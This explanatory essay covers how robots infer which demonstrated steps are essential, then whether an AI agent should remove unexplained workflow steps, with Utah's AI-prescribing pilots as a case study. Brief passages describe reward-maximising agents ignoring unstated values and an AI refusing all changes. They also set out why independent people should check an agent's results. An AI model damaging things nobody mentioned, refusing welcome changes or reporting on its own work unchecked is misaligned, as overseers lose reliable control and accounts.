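Watching a second person can show a robot that two steps work in either order. To learn why the order matters when it does, the robot needs to know what each step contributes to the ones after it. Roboticists describe an action by its preconditions (the facts that must hold before it will work) and its effects (the facts it makes true or false). *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) explains that a robot can then plan by looking for a sequence in which the effects of each action satisfy the preconditions of the next.

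For tea made with an electric kettle, the description might be:

| Action | What must be true first | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Open the lid | Lid closed | Lid open |
| Fill the kettle | Lid open | Kettle full |
| Close the lid | Lid open | Lid closed |
| Press the switch | Kettle full, lid closed | Water boils, then the kettle switches off |
| Set out a cup with a tea bag | Cup clean | Cup ready |
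| Pour | Water boiled, cup ready | Tea in the cup |

A step is essential if a later step, or the goal itself, requires its effect and nothing else would produce it. The robot can check this by working backwards from the goal. Pouring requires boiled water, boiling requires a full kettle, and filling requires an open lid. The answer depends on the starting state, since opening the lid is unnecessary if it is already open.

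It is harder to tell whether closing the lid is essential, because the water boils either way. Many kettles switch themselves off when steam reaches a sensor. If the lid is open, the steam escapes and the kettle may boil dry. A robot that believed the switch needed only a full kettle would skip closing the lid. A demonstration gives the robot only the left-hand column of the table, and the robot has to work out the other two.

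### What the teacher always does

Early researchers looked for whatever a teacher did consistently. Calinon, Guenter and Billard (2007), in *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*, recorded several signals from the robot during demonstrations and used the correlations among them to define a good imitation. The robot then calculated the movement that best met this standard in a new setting and with its own body.

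A robot can infer which parts of a demonstration matter from what stays consistent across repetitions. As a simplified example, suppose a teacher pours tea three times, and the spout stops 20, 50 and 80 cm along the counter. Measured from the centre of the cup, it stops at −1, 0 and 1 cm. The variance is 900 cm² along the counter but only 1 cm² relative to the cup. If the cup now stands at 110 cm and the robot weights each average stopping position by one divided by its variance, the spout will stop less than a millimetre from the cup's centre. Calinon and Billard's *A Probabilistic Programming by Demonstration Framework Handling Constraints in Joint Space* applies this kind of reasoning to joint angles as well as hand position, using two robot arms that handled and moved objects.

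How much a movement varies across demonstrations is a good guide to how precisely the robot should perform it, but a poor one to whether it is necessary. A teacher may repeat a useless habit very consistently. An essential step may also vary a great deal if, like closing the lid, it can be done from any angle and at any speed.

Robots that only copy demonstrations do little to separate essential steps from unnecessary ones. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes four models, each trained on 100 demonstrations, with pauses and detours in 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% of the examples. The trained robots smoothed out some of the jerkiness but kept most of the unnecessary path.

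A robot can also look for facts that are always true before an action succeeds. Suppose it watches the same person make tea on three mornings:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out the cup | Before filling the kettle | While the water boils | Before filling the kettle |
| Closes the lid before pressing the switch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turns the cup's handle to the left | Yes | Yes | Yes |
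| Result | Tea | Tea | Tea |

The robot can tell from Tuesday's demonstration that the cup can wait until the kettle is on. But it can't tell from these mornings whether the tea depends on the lid, the handle, both or neither, even though she turns the handle only out of habit. All four possibilities predict tea on all three mornings, so the demonstrations leave their relative probabilities unchanged, as would three hundred more mornings of the same routine.

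Newer systems use foundation models, which are trained on broad collections of text and images, to divide a demonstration into parts. In *Teach and Grow* (2026), an AI agent splits each demonstration wherever the state of the task changes, for example when a drawer opens. It matches the parts that achieve the same thing, keeps the order and effects they share, and plans new grasps and paths for each scene. This should remove accidental differences in timing and movement, but the agent may keep an unnecessary habit that appears in every demonstration, or miss a step that has no visible effect.

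### Comparing the demonstration with a shortcut

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* describes a system that also considers what the demonstrator could have done instead. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, proposes short Python programs that might describe the task. Each program turns a scene into instructions for a planner, specifying which facts to make true, in what order, and which conditions to maintain. The planner scores the programs against one to three demonstrations, and the model uses the scores and error reports to write better programs.

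A program scores zero if any demonstration fails to satisfy it. Otherwise, it scores well if someone with the goal it describes would probably have chosen the demonstrated plan over the alternatives. It also scores higher for being specific. If few easy ways to put a mug on a coaster keep it upright, a demonstrator who keeps it upright probably means to.

This method can keep a step even when its purpose is unknown. Suppose making tea takes 12 units of effort with the lid closed and 10 with it open. The method allows for some poor choices by the demonstrator. With the setting used in its simulated tests, someone who only wanted tea would close the lid 27% of the time, while someone who wanted tea made with a closed lid would always close it. Each demonstration with the lid closed favours the program that includes this step by a factor of 3.7, and three favour it by a factor of about 51, before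 counting any credit the program gets for being more specific.

The system can also favor simple programs. If this preference made the program that includes closing the lid 100 times less probable before any demonstrations, the system would need four demonstrations to keep the step; three would not be enough. If closing the lid took only 0.2 units of effort, it would need seven. A preference for simple programs is therefore most likely to discard quick precautions, especially when demonstrations are few, which is the situation the system is designed for. By the same arithmetic, the system would keep any habit that took noticeable effort.

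A more serious problem arises when the planner cannot represent what a step does. On the real robot, the perception system recorded whether an object exists, is on another object, is in another object, or is a container. The robot could pick up, place and drop objects. None of these facts or skills covers a hinged lid or a switch, and the method treats details outside its record as noise, apart from their effect on cost and specificity. Closing the lid makes the demonstration longer, but that counts equally against every candidate program because none of them can include the lid. The robot would therefore leave out both the lid and the switch. Cold water in the cup would immediately show that the switch had been missed, but leaving the lid open would have no such obvious result.

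On simulated tasks of moving shapes around a table, the system succeeded in 59% of new scenes after three demonstrations, compared with 22% when the vision-language model judged its own programs without the planner's scores. On a real robot arm, it identified the intended task in three of four sorting and tidying jobs. It planned the correct behaviour in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three, compared with 10% after three without the planner's scores. These gains are large, but the tasks were ones where everything that matters is visible in the positions of the objects.

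Other researchers are trying to extend what robots can represent. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) and *SkillWrapper* (2025) both use foundation models to invent predicates, which are statements about a scene that can be true or false, such as "the lid is closed". A robot with that predicate could consider whether the switch depends on the lid being closed, but to find out, it would still need a case in which the lid was open.

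### When something goes wrong

Suppose that on Thursday the tea-maker forgets to close the lid but does everything else as usual, and the kettle fails to switch off. That rules out two of the four possibilities. Either only the lid matters, or both the lid and the handle do. On Friday she closes the lid but leaves the handle pointing right, and the tea is fine, so only the lid matters. If she had made both changes on Thursday, the failure would have ruled out only the possibility that neither mattered.

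Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, gave a robot this kind of evidence about a step that looks pointless. The robot had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. A bright light inside the cupboard stopped its camera from recognising anything there, and the cupboard door, when open, blocked the light switch. The researchers gave the robot skills such as opening a door and turning the switch, but did not tell it how the skills depended on one another.

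From 167 uses of these skills, the robot learned that it could handle the bottle in the cupboard only if the door was open and the switch was off, though it learned nothing about glare. It could then plan a move in about five milliseconds. To take the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, it opened the cooler, went to the cupboard, turned off the light, opened the cupboard and then went back for the bottle.

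The robot could do this because its records included situations where a skill was unavailable. Encountering these situations was harmless because each skill was able to check whether it could start. A kettle has no such check, and its switch works even with the lid open.

The robot also learned some false rules. Because of a glitch in one recording, it learned that driving to the cupboard had about a 4% chance of flipping the light switch. It also learned that it could take the bottle from the cupboard only if there was no bottle in the cooler. This rule was reliable with one bottle, which had to be in the cupboard if it was in neither the cooler nor the robot's hand, but it would fail with two.

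Recent systems improve by revising their instructions after failures. In *ReSkill* (2026), an AI agent wrote robot programs for four stacking and sorting tasks, with or without first studying a demonstration. A demonstration helped it reach its first success sooner, but reliable success still came from revising the program. The best results were similar, at seven or eight successes out of eight with a demonstration and six to eight without.

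Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, measured the effect of practice more directly. Their system writes notes on a task from one demonstration, practises in a simulator, and corrects the notes when it fails. On ten tasks, it succeeded 78.5% of the time with notes from the demonstration and practice, 69.0% with notes from the demonstration alone, and 68.0% with only the written instruction. With practice but no demonstration, it succeeded only 56.5% of the time, partly because it never learned two of the tasks.

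This system is better at finding missing details through practice than at removing useless ones. It revises its notes only after a failure, and keeps a revision only if it turns that failure into a success. Turning the cup's handle to the left never causes a failure, so nothing would prompt the system to delete that step.

### Leaving a step out

A direct way to test whether a step is needed is to repeat the procedure without it and keep everything else the same. A robot can test ten steps this way in ten trials. But omitting one step at a time can miss steps that back each other up. The tea-maker can leave the kettle's lid open if she stays to switch the kettle off by hand, or leave the room if she closes the lid. Each precaution looks unnecessary when tested alone, because the kettle boils dry only if she omits both. Testing every pair among ten steps takes 45 trials, and testing every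 combination of kept and dropped steps takes 1,024.

A simulator makes it practical to run this many trials without breaking real objects. Fang and colleagues argue that a practice environment must be resettable and faithful to the task. What was learned in their simulator carried over to a different, physical robot, which succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts at pressing a bell, lifting a roller, moving a playing card and stacking bowls. These tasks depend mainly on position and contact, which simulators represent well.

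A simulator can reveal only the harms that someone has built into it. *KnowDemo* (2026) generates robot demonstrations from videos of people, and its simulator accepts an attempt only if every subtask meets its conditions. The checks cover how objects move with the gripper, whether they rest stably, the state of the joints and the shape of the destination, but not steam. If the simulated kettle always switches itself off, a robot will find nothing wrong with leaving the lid open, however many times it tries.

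In a real kitchen, the difficulty is the number of trials. If leaving the lid open causes harm only occasionally, perhaps because someone is usually there to switch the kettle off, the robot will need many omissions to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm:

| Chance of harm per omission | Omissions needed | Time at one a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 5 days |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 2 months |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 months |
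| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 years |

If closing the lid takes two seconds, skipping it 299 times saves about ten minutes, and by then the robot will probably have ruined a kettle. When a step is this quick, it is usually better to keep it than to test whether it matters by leaving it out.

Skipping a step to test whether it matters can do more damage when the effect is delayed. Suppose that steam from the open kettle slowly warps the cupboard above it, and the damage shows after a year. A robot that tests this by leaving the lid open every day will have skipped the step 365 times before it sees the damage. To rule out other causes, it would also need to compare a similar kitchen where someone always closed the lid.

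An irreversible harm also rules out a second try, so the robot needs to stop the trial before the harm occurs. It could open the lid, stand beside the kettle with a timer, and switch it off by hand if it was still boiling after a minute. This would reveal the problem without ruining anything, but the robot would only know what to time if it already suspected that the lid affected the switch-off. If it didn't know what a step was for, it would have to watch for every kind of harm at once.

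### Asking the person

A kettle's manual may include an instruction to close the lid, and reading it takes much less effort than any trial. But manuals also contain warnings that mainly protect the manufacturer, and they leave out what an owner has learned about her own kettle, such as having to hold down a worn switch.

The owner can fill some of these gaps. In *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026), people wrote step-by-step instructions for a hospital robot. Software then removed any step that a later one implied, since a robot told to deliver medicine can work out that it must first pick up the medicine. People could put back any step they cared about. In a version with two set goals, 21 of 28 shortened lists met both. Those 21 lists averaged 9.5 steps at first, 4.5 after the software shortened them, and 3.9 after people made their own changes.

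Removing a step this way is safe if the planner would restore it when necessary. A planner will always restore "open the lid", because it cannot fill the kettle otherwise. But if its model omits the fact that the kettle needs steam to switch off, it will never restore "close the lid", so the robot will close the lid only if that step stays on the list. People in the study restored few steps, but they were giving instructions for deliveries, where the reason for each step is usually clear.

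Asking takes up someone's time, so the robot also has to decide when a question is worthwhile. *CATWAY* (2026) assigns penalties to a robot that must carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and zero for carrying out a clear and safe one. Asking has a penalty of 1 if the instruction was safe and 2 if it was not. The same figures can guide a robot deciding whether to leave the lid open. If the chance that this is unsafe is *q*, the average penalty is 20*q* for going ahead and 1 + *q* for asking, so the robot should ask whenever *q* is above about 5%.

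Asking the demonstrator about an unsafe step prevents harm only if her answer is right. She may be wrong, like the cooks who told interviewers that the wood ash in their cornmeal was only a custom. The robot can guard against this by asking what happened when she left the step out, as well as why she does it. If she remembers that the kettle boiled dry when she left the lid open, the robot learns the result of omitting the step without having to test it. If she has never left the lid open, her opinion that closing it doesn't matter is only a guess.

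## Should an AI keep steps in human work that nobody can explain?

A robot can ask its owner why she closes the kettle lid, but the person who introduced a step in an office may have left years ago. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up its payments to suppliers, and the agent finds that every payment waits overnight between approval and sending. Nobody at the company knows why. Someone may have introduced the wait after a fraud, to allow time to catch false invoices. Or the old banking software may have sent payments only at night, in which case the wait has had no purpose since the company replaced that software.

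### A fence across a road

The classic argument for leaving the wait alone comes from *The Thing* (1929), by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. He imagines a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use in it and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer refuses and tells him to go away and think. If he can come back and say what the fence is for, the second reformer may let him destroy it.

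Chesterton expects the fence to have a use because somebody built it, probably thinking it would be good for somebody. He accepts removing it if a reformer learns how it came to be there and finds that its purpose was bad from the start, has become bad, or no longer applies.

The argument combines two claims, and a company could accept either one without the other. The first, about evidence, is that a step probably has a use if people introduced it and have kept it ever since. The second, about duty, is that whoever wants to remove the step should be the one to find out whether it does.

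### How much does survival prove?

Some made-up numbers illustrate how much a step's survival should count as evidence that it is useful. Suppose one in five unexplained steps is useful, which makes the odds 1 to 4. Suppose also that there is an even chance someone once tried dropping the overnight wait. If they did and the wait was useless, nobody would have brought it back. If it was useful, there is a 90% chance that someone noticed the harm, traced it to the missing wait and restored the step.

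A useless step then has a 50% chance of surviving. A useful one has a 95% chance, because it survives if nobody tries to drop it (50%) or if someone drops it and restores it (45%). The new odds are

1/4 × 0.95/0.50 = 0.475,

so the probability that the wait is useful rises from 20% to about 32%. With other assumptions, the result is:

| Chance that someone has tried dropping the step | Chance that they would notice the harm and restore it | Probability that a surviving step is useful |
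|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 90% | 32% |
| 90% | 90% | 69% |

If nobody ever tries removing steps, useless steps survive along with useful ones, so a step's survival isn't evidence that it's useful. The same is true if people never notice the harm from removing a step, which is close to the situation with slow cassava poisoning. One exception is harm serious enough to eliminate the people who skipped the step. If a firm drops a check and goes bankrupt, it leaves no procedure for others to copy, even if its managers never understood what went wrong.

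A step's age therefore matters less than how often people have tried to do without it. A waiting period that the company dropped last spring and restored in the summer has better support than one that has lasted thirty years in an office where nobody changes anything. Chesterton knew that people can defend a mistake once it is old enough to look traditional. He joked in a 1924 newspaper column, included in First Things' *chesterton on checks and balances* (2010), that "the business of Conservatives is to prevent mistakes from being corrected".

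A rise from 20% to 32% also seldom changes what the agent should do. Under the keep-or-drop rule, it matters only if the wait costs the company between 20% and 32% of the loss it might prevent. Below that range, the agent should keep the wait even without the evidence from the step's survival, and above it, the agent should drop the wait anyway. The size of the possible loss usually matters more than how long the step has lasted.

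### Who should find out?

There is a good reason to make people investigate the wait before they abolish it. They get the credit for faster payments, while the harm from a fraud may fall on somebody else. Without a duty to investigate, they will probably look less carefully than they should.

But investigating takes time. If it takes eight hours to trace the history of a step that takes two minutes a week, removing the step will take more than four years to save that much time. If the step takes half an hour a day, removing it will save eight hours in 16 working days. It makes sense to investigate steps that take a lot of time and leave quick ones alone. An AI agent can also search ten years of emails much faster than an employee can, so it has less reason to skip the search.

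The fence argument is weakest when the search for a reason finds nothing, because Chesterton assumes that somebody once knew the reason. That may never have been true of opaque practices such as adding wood ash to cornmeal. A strict rule that nobody may remove a step until they can explain it would preserve these practices, but it would also preserve equally mysterious mistakes forever.

Finding a reason for a step can also mislead whoever removes it. Henrich's imaginary mother had a reason for the cassava steps, so she would have passed the test and still harmed her family. An agent that has found one purpose for the overnight wait should therefore still check whether anything else now depends on it. For example, the bank's fraud team may now rely on the evening to raise queries, even if the wait began with the old software.

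A step may also help one group and harm another. In Chesterton's account, the builder of the fence thought it would be good for somebody, but Chesterton doesn't specify whom. The overnight wait lets the company keep its money for an extra day, while its suppliers are paid a day later. The finance director might defend the wait for that reason, even if it has never stopped a fraud. An agent that asked only the finance director would get a reason to keep the wait, but not a fair assessment of whether it should stay.

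### Steps that never had a reason

When AI writes software, it is less safe to assume that somebody had a reason for every step. A language model may add a pause or a second check because similar programs contain one, without any person deciding that this program needs it. The system that Wynn and colleagues tested made a similar mistake when it treated other models' habits as requirements. If an AI wrote the payment software, the wait may have been added without anyone having a reason for it.

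An agent should then start from a lower probability. If only one in 20 such steps is useful, surviving in the conditions of the earlier example raises the probability from 5% to about 9%. The probability stays above zero because models learn from programs that people wrote, and a pause that a model copied may protect against the same problem as the original. Other programs may also have come to depend on the pause. For example, a stock system that reads the payment file at midnight may now need a wait that was originally added for no reason.

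People can often test a change to software on a copy. An engineer can remove the pause from a duplicate of the payment system, run last month's invoices through it and see what breaks. That is much easier than finding out what a kitchen habit does, but the test will not show how fraudsters would respond to the change.

### What people have already left alone

Agents can damage things people care about simply because nobody thought to mention them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that reinforcement learning agents, which learn to maximise a reward, are indifferent to anything the reward leaves out. An agent rewarded only for paying suppliers quickly has no reason to keep a log of who approved each payment. Even a written instruction to keep the log may not be enough, as *SIGIL* found.

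Shah and colleagues proposed that a robot could work out some of these unstated wishes from how it finds the world. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room, yet the vase is intact. The robot considers the routes she might have taken under different preferences and calculates how likely each preference was to leave the room as it is.

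Suppose someone who did not care about the vase would have had a 70% chance of breaking it by now, and someone who did care, a 5% chance. An intact vase is then about 3.2 times (0.95/0.30) as likely if Alice cares about it as if she doesn't. If the robot started with even odds, it should now be 76% sure that she does.

This is the same calculation as the survival update, and it fails in the same circumstances. In another of the simulated rooms, the vase stood far from any sensible route to Alice's goal. She would have left it intact whether she cared about it or not, so the robot learned almost nothing from finding it intact and broke it on the way to its own goal. The failure depended on the robot knowing where Alice had started. Otherwise, it would also have considered routes on which she might have broken the vase.

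The researchers compared their method with two more cautious ones, both of which protected the distant vase. The first penalised the robot for changing the room from how it had found it. When the room contained a moving toy train, this robot stepped on the train and broke it, because a broken train stays in one place. The second penalised the robot for making any state of the room harder to reach. This robot left the train intact, but would not use up a battery to keep it running unless that was part of its task. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences did replace the battery, because the train was still running and Alice had evidently used one battery already.

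Much like the two cautious methods, an AI that refuses to change any unexplained step will protect things whose value nobody has shown, but it will also refuse changes that people would welcome. The alternative is to infer people's preferences, but the evidence for this comes from small simulated worlds, where the researchers told the robot how everything worked and which features might matter. An office agent would first have to recognise that people might care about the overnight wait.

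*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) later applied the idea more widely. It treats the state in which a robot finds its surroundings as a kind of implicit human choice, alongside more direct feedback such as reward and punishment. In its example, a robot can reach a goal by crossing a spotless carpet or taking a paved path. Walking on the carpet would have left marks, so people have probably avoided it on purpose, and the robot should too. Similarly, an agent could learn more from payment software that records every attempt to skip the wait than from software that keeps no record.

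*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated bodies that move continuously, where a program cannot list every possible past. The program learns to simulate backwards from the observed state, then simulates forwards using its current estimate of the reward, and adjusts the estimate until the two simulations match. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, it could infer how the cheetah had got there and copy the movement.

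Lindner and colleagues also describe a limit of this method that would matter in an office. If Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, a robot can't tell from the mess how tidy he would like the room to be. Similarly, the company may have kept its overnight wait because nobody has had time to get rid of it.

### Asking, comparing and withdrawing

If an unexplained step takes little time or money, the agent should by default leave it in place and report that it could not find the reason. If the step takes a lot of either, the agent should propose a way to find the reason to someone with the authority to approve it.

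The easiest way to find out why a step exists is to ask. The agent can write to the accounts staff, the bank and the suppliers, and search for the week the wait began. If the company installed new software that week, or had just lost money to a fraud, the agent has a likely explanation to check. A lack of objections is weaker evidence that the step can be removed, because people who don't remember why it exists won't object to losing it.

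Running the old and new procedures side by side can provide evidence even when nobody remembers the reason for a step. The company keeps the overnight wait, while the agent records which payments it would have sent at once and how many of those were cancelled before morning. Suppose staff cancelled three out of 2,000 payments, all of them for false invoices of $10,000 each. The wait then saved $30,000, or $15 per payment, which the company can compare with what the delay costs. Unlike omission testing, this does not require anyone to suffer the harm first.

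Its weakness is that the wait is still in place. If fraudsters avoid the company because they know it holds payments overnight, hardly anyone will need to cancel a payment. The wait will then look useless until the company removes it and fraud increases.

To detect effects like this, the company has to actually remove the step, and it can limit the damage by removing it in stages. The agent might start by sending payments without the wait if they are under $100 and go to suppliers the company has used for years, then raise the limit if all goes well. But the wait was least likely to matter for these payments, so success with them is poor evidence that a large payment to a new supplier can safely skip it.

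### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is phasing out a physician's approval of each prescription in a medical pilot. Nolla Health began the one-year pilot in October 2026, using an AI to prescribe topical treatments, such as creams, to adults with mild to moderate acne. The reason for physician approval is well known, so this is not an unexplained step, but the details of the pilot show what removing a step in stages can and cannot detect.

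The pilot has three stages of physician review, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 in the next stage | Review every prescription after the AI has issued it |
| Everyone after that | Review a sample |

Accounts differ on how often the later reviews take place. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. In an announcement quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the company promises at least weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly reviews of a 10% sample in the third. Physicians will also review every case that involves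 a side effect or that the AI refers to them.

To move from one stage to the next, the company must meet targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. It also needs written approval from the state.

The 95% agreement target is fairly demanding. If physicians would agree with the AI only 90% of the time in the long run, it has about a 6% chance of meeting the target over 100 prescriptions. If they would agree 96% of the time, roughly the rate the company reports from earlier cases, the chance is about 79%. But measuring agreement cannot reveal a mistake that the AI and physicians both make.

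The target of no serious adverse events is much easier to meet by luck. In the first stage, physicians can stop a bad prescription, so an absence of harm reflects their work as well as the AI's. In the second, they review prescriptions only afterwards, but if one patient in 1,000 would suffer serious harm, there is still a 61% chance that 500 patients would get through without any. In the third, physicians would probably need about 3,000 reviews to find an error that rare. If they review 10% of prescriptions, the AI would have issued about 30,000 by then. A rare harm from leaving the kettle lid open would be hard to find for the same reason. Patients will report a burning rash themselves, but the sample is the main protection against errors they do not notice.

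These gaps are tolerable for acne creams, which the company chose because they are well understood and low-risk, but they would matter much more for a drug with slow or hidden side effects. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company is exploring whether to prescribe birth control. Success with acne would be weak evidence that doing so is safe.

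The pilot also lets patients get their prescriptions without visiting a doctor's office from the first day. A dermatologist who examines someone's acne in person might also notice a suspicious mole on her back, which an app that scans her face will miss. No measure of agreement about acne treatment would show the missed mole. The company argues that the app will free dermatologists to spend more time on patients at risk of skin cancer, and a patient who would never have seen a doctor loses nothing. Still, to find out whether skipping the visit leads to missed diagnoses, the state would have to compare how often doctors find other conditions in patients who use the app and in similar patients who visit a clinic.

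### Who decides whether it worked?

An earlier Utah pilot led to a dispute over who should make that judgement. Since January 2026, an AI platform called Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Physicians must check the first 250 renewals for each class of drug, then about 10% of later ones at random, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Restarting the count for each class is sensible because a system that is safe with one kind of drug may not be safe with another.

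In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Another law firm, Hooper Lundy, reports that the board thought it was best placed to judge whether the renewals met the standard of care. But the state's AI office found that the platform was operating safely and declined to suspend the pilot.

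The office included members of the licensing board when it developed the acne pilot. Its director told KSL that Nolla Health reports monthly on matters such as how many patients it has served and what outcomes it has observed. This makes the party removing a step do the investigating, as Chesterton wanted, but much of the evidence then comes from a company that wants the pilot to succeed.

Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a pilot like this can waive state requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether the system needed approval as a medical device. The payment agent has the same problem if the company's insurance turns out to require the overnight wait, because the company can't waive its insurer's condition by itself.

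If the agent removes the wait, someone else should also report on the results. An agent told to speed up payments will have figures on delays, but it may have no reason to look for false invoices. Someone in accounts should count those and be able to restore the wait without the agent's help.
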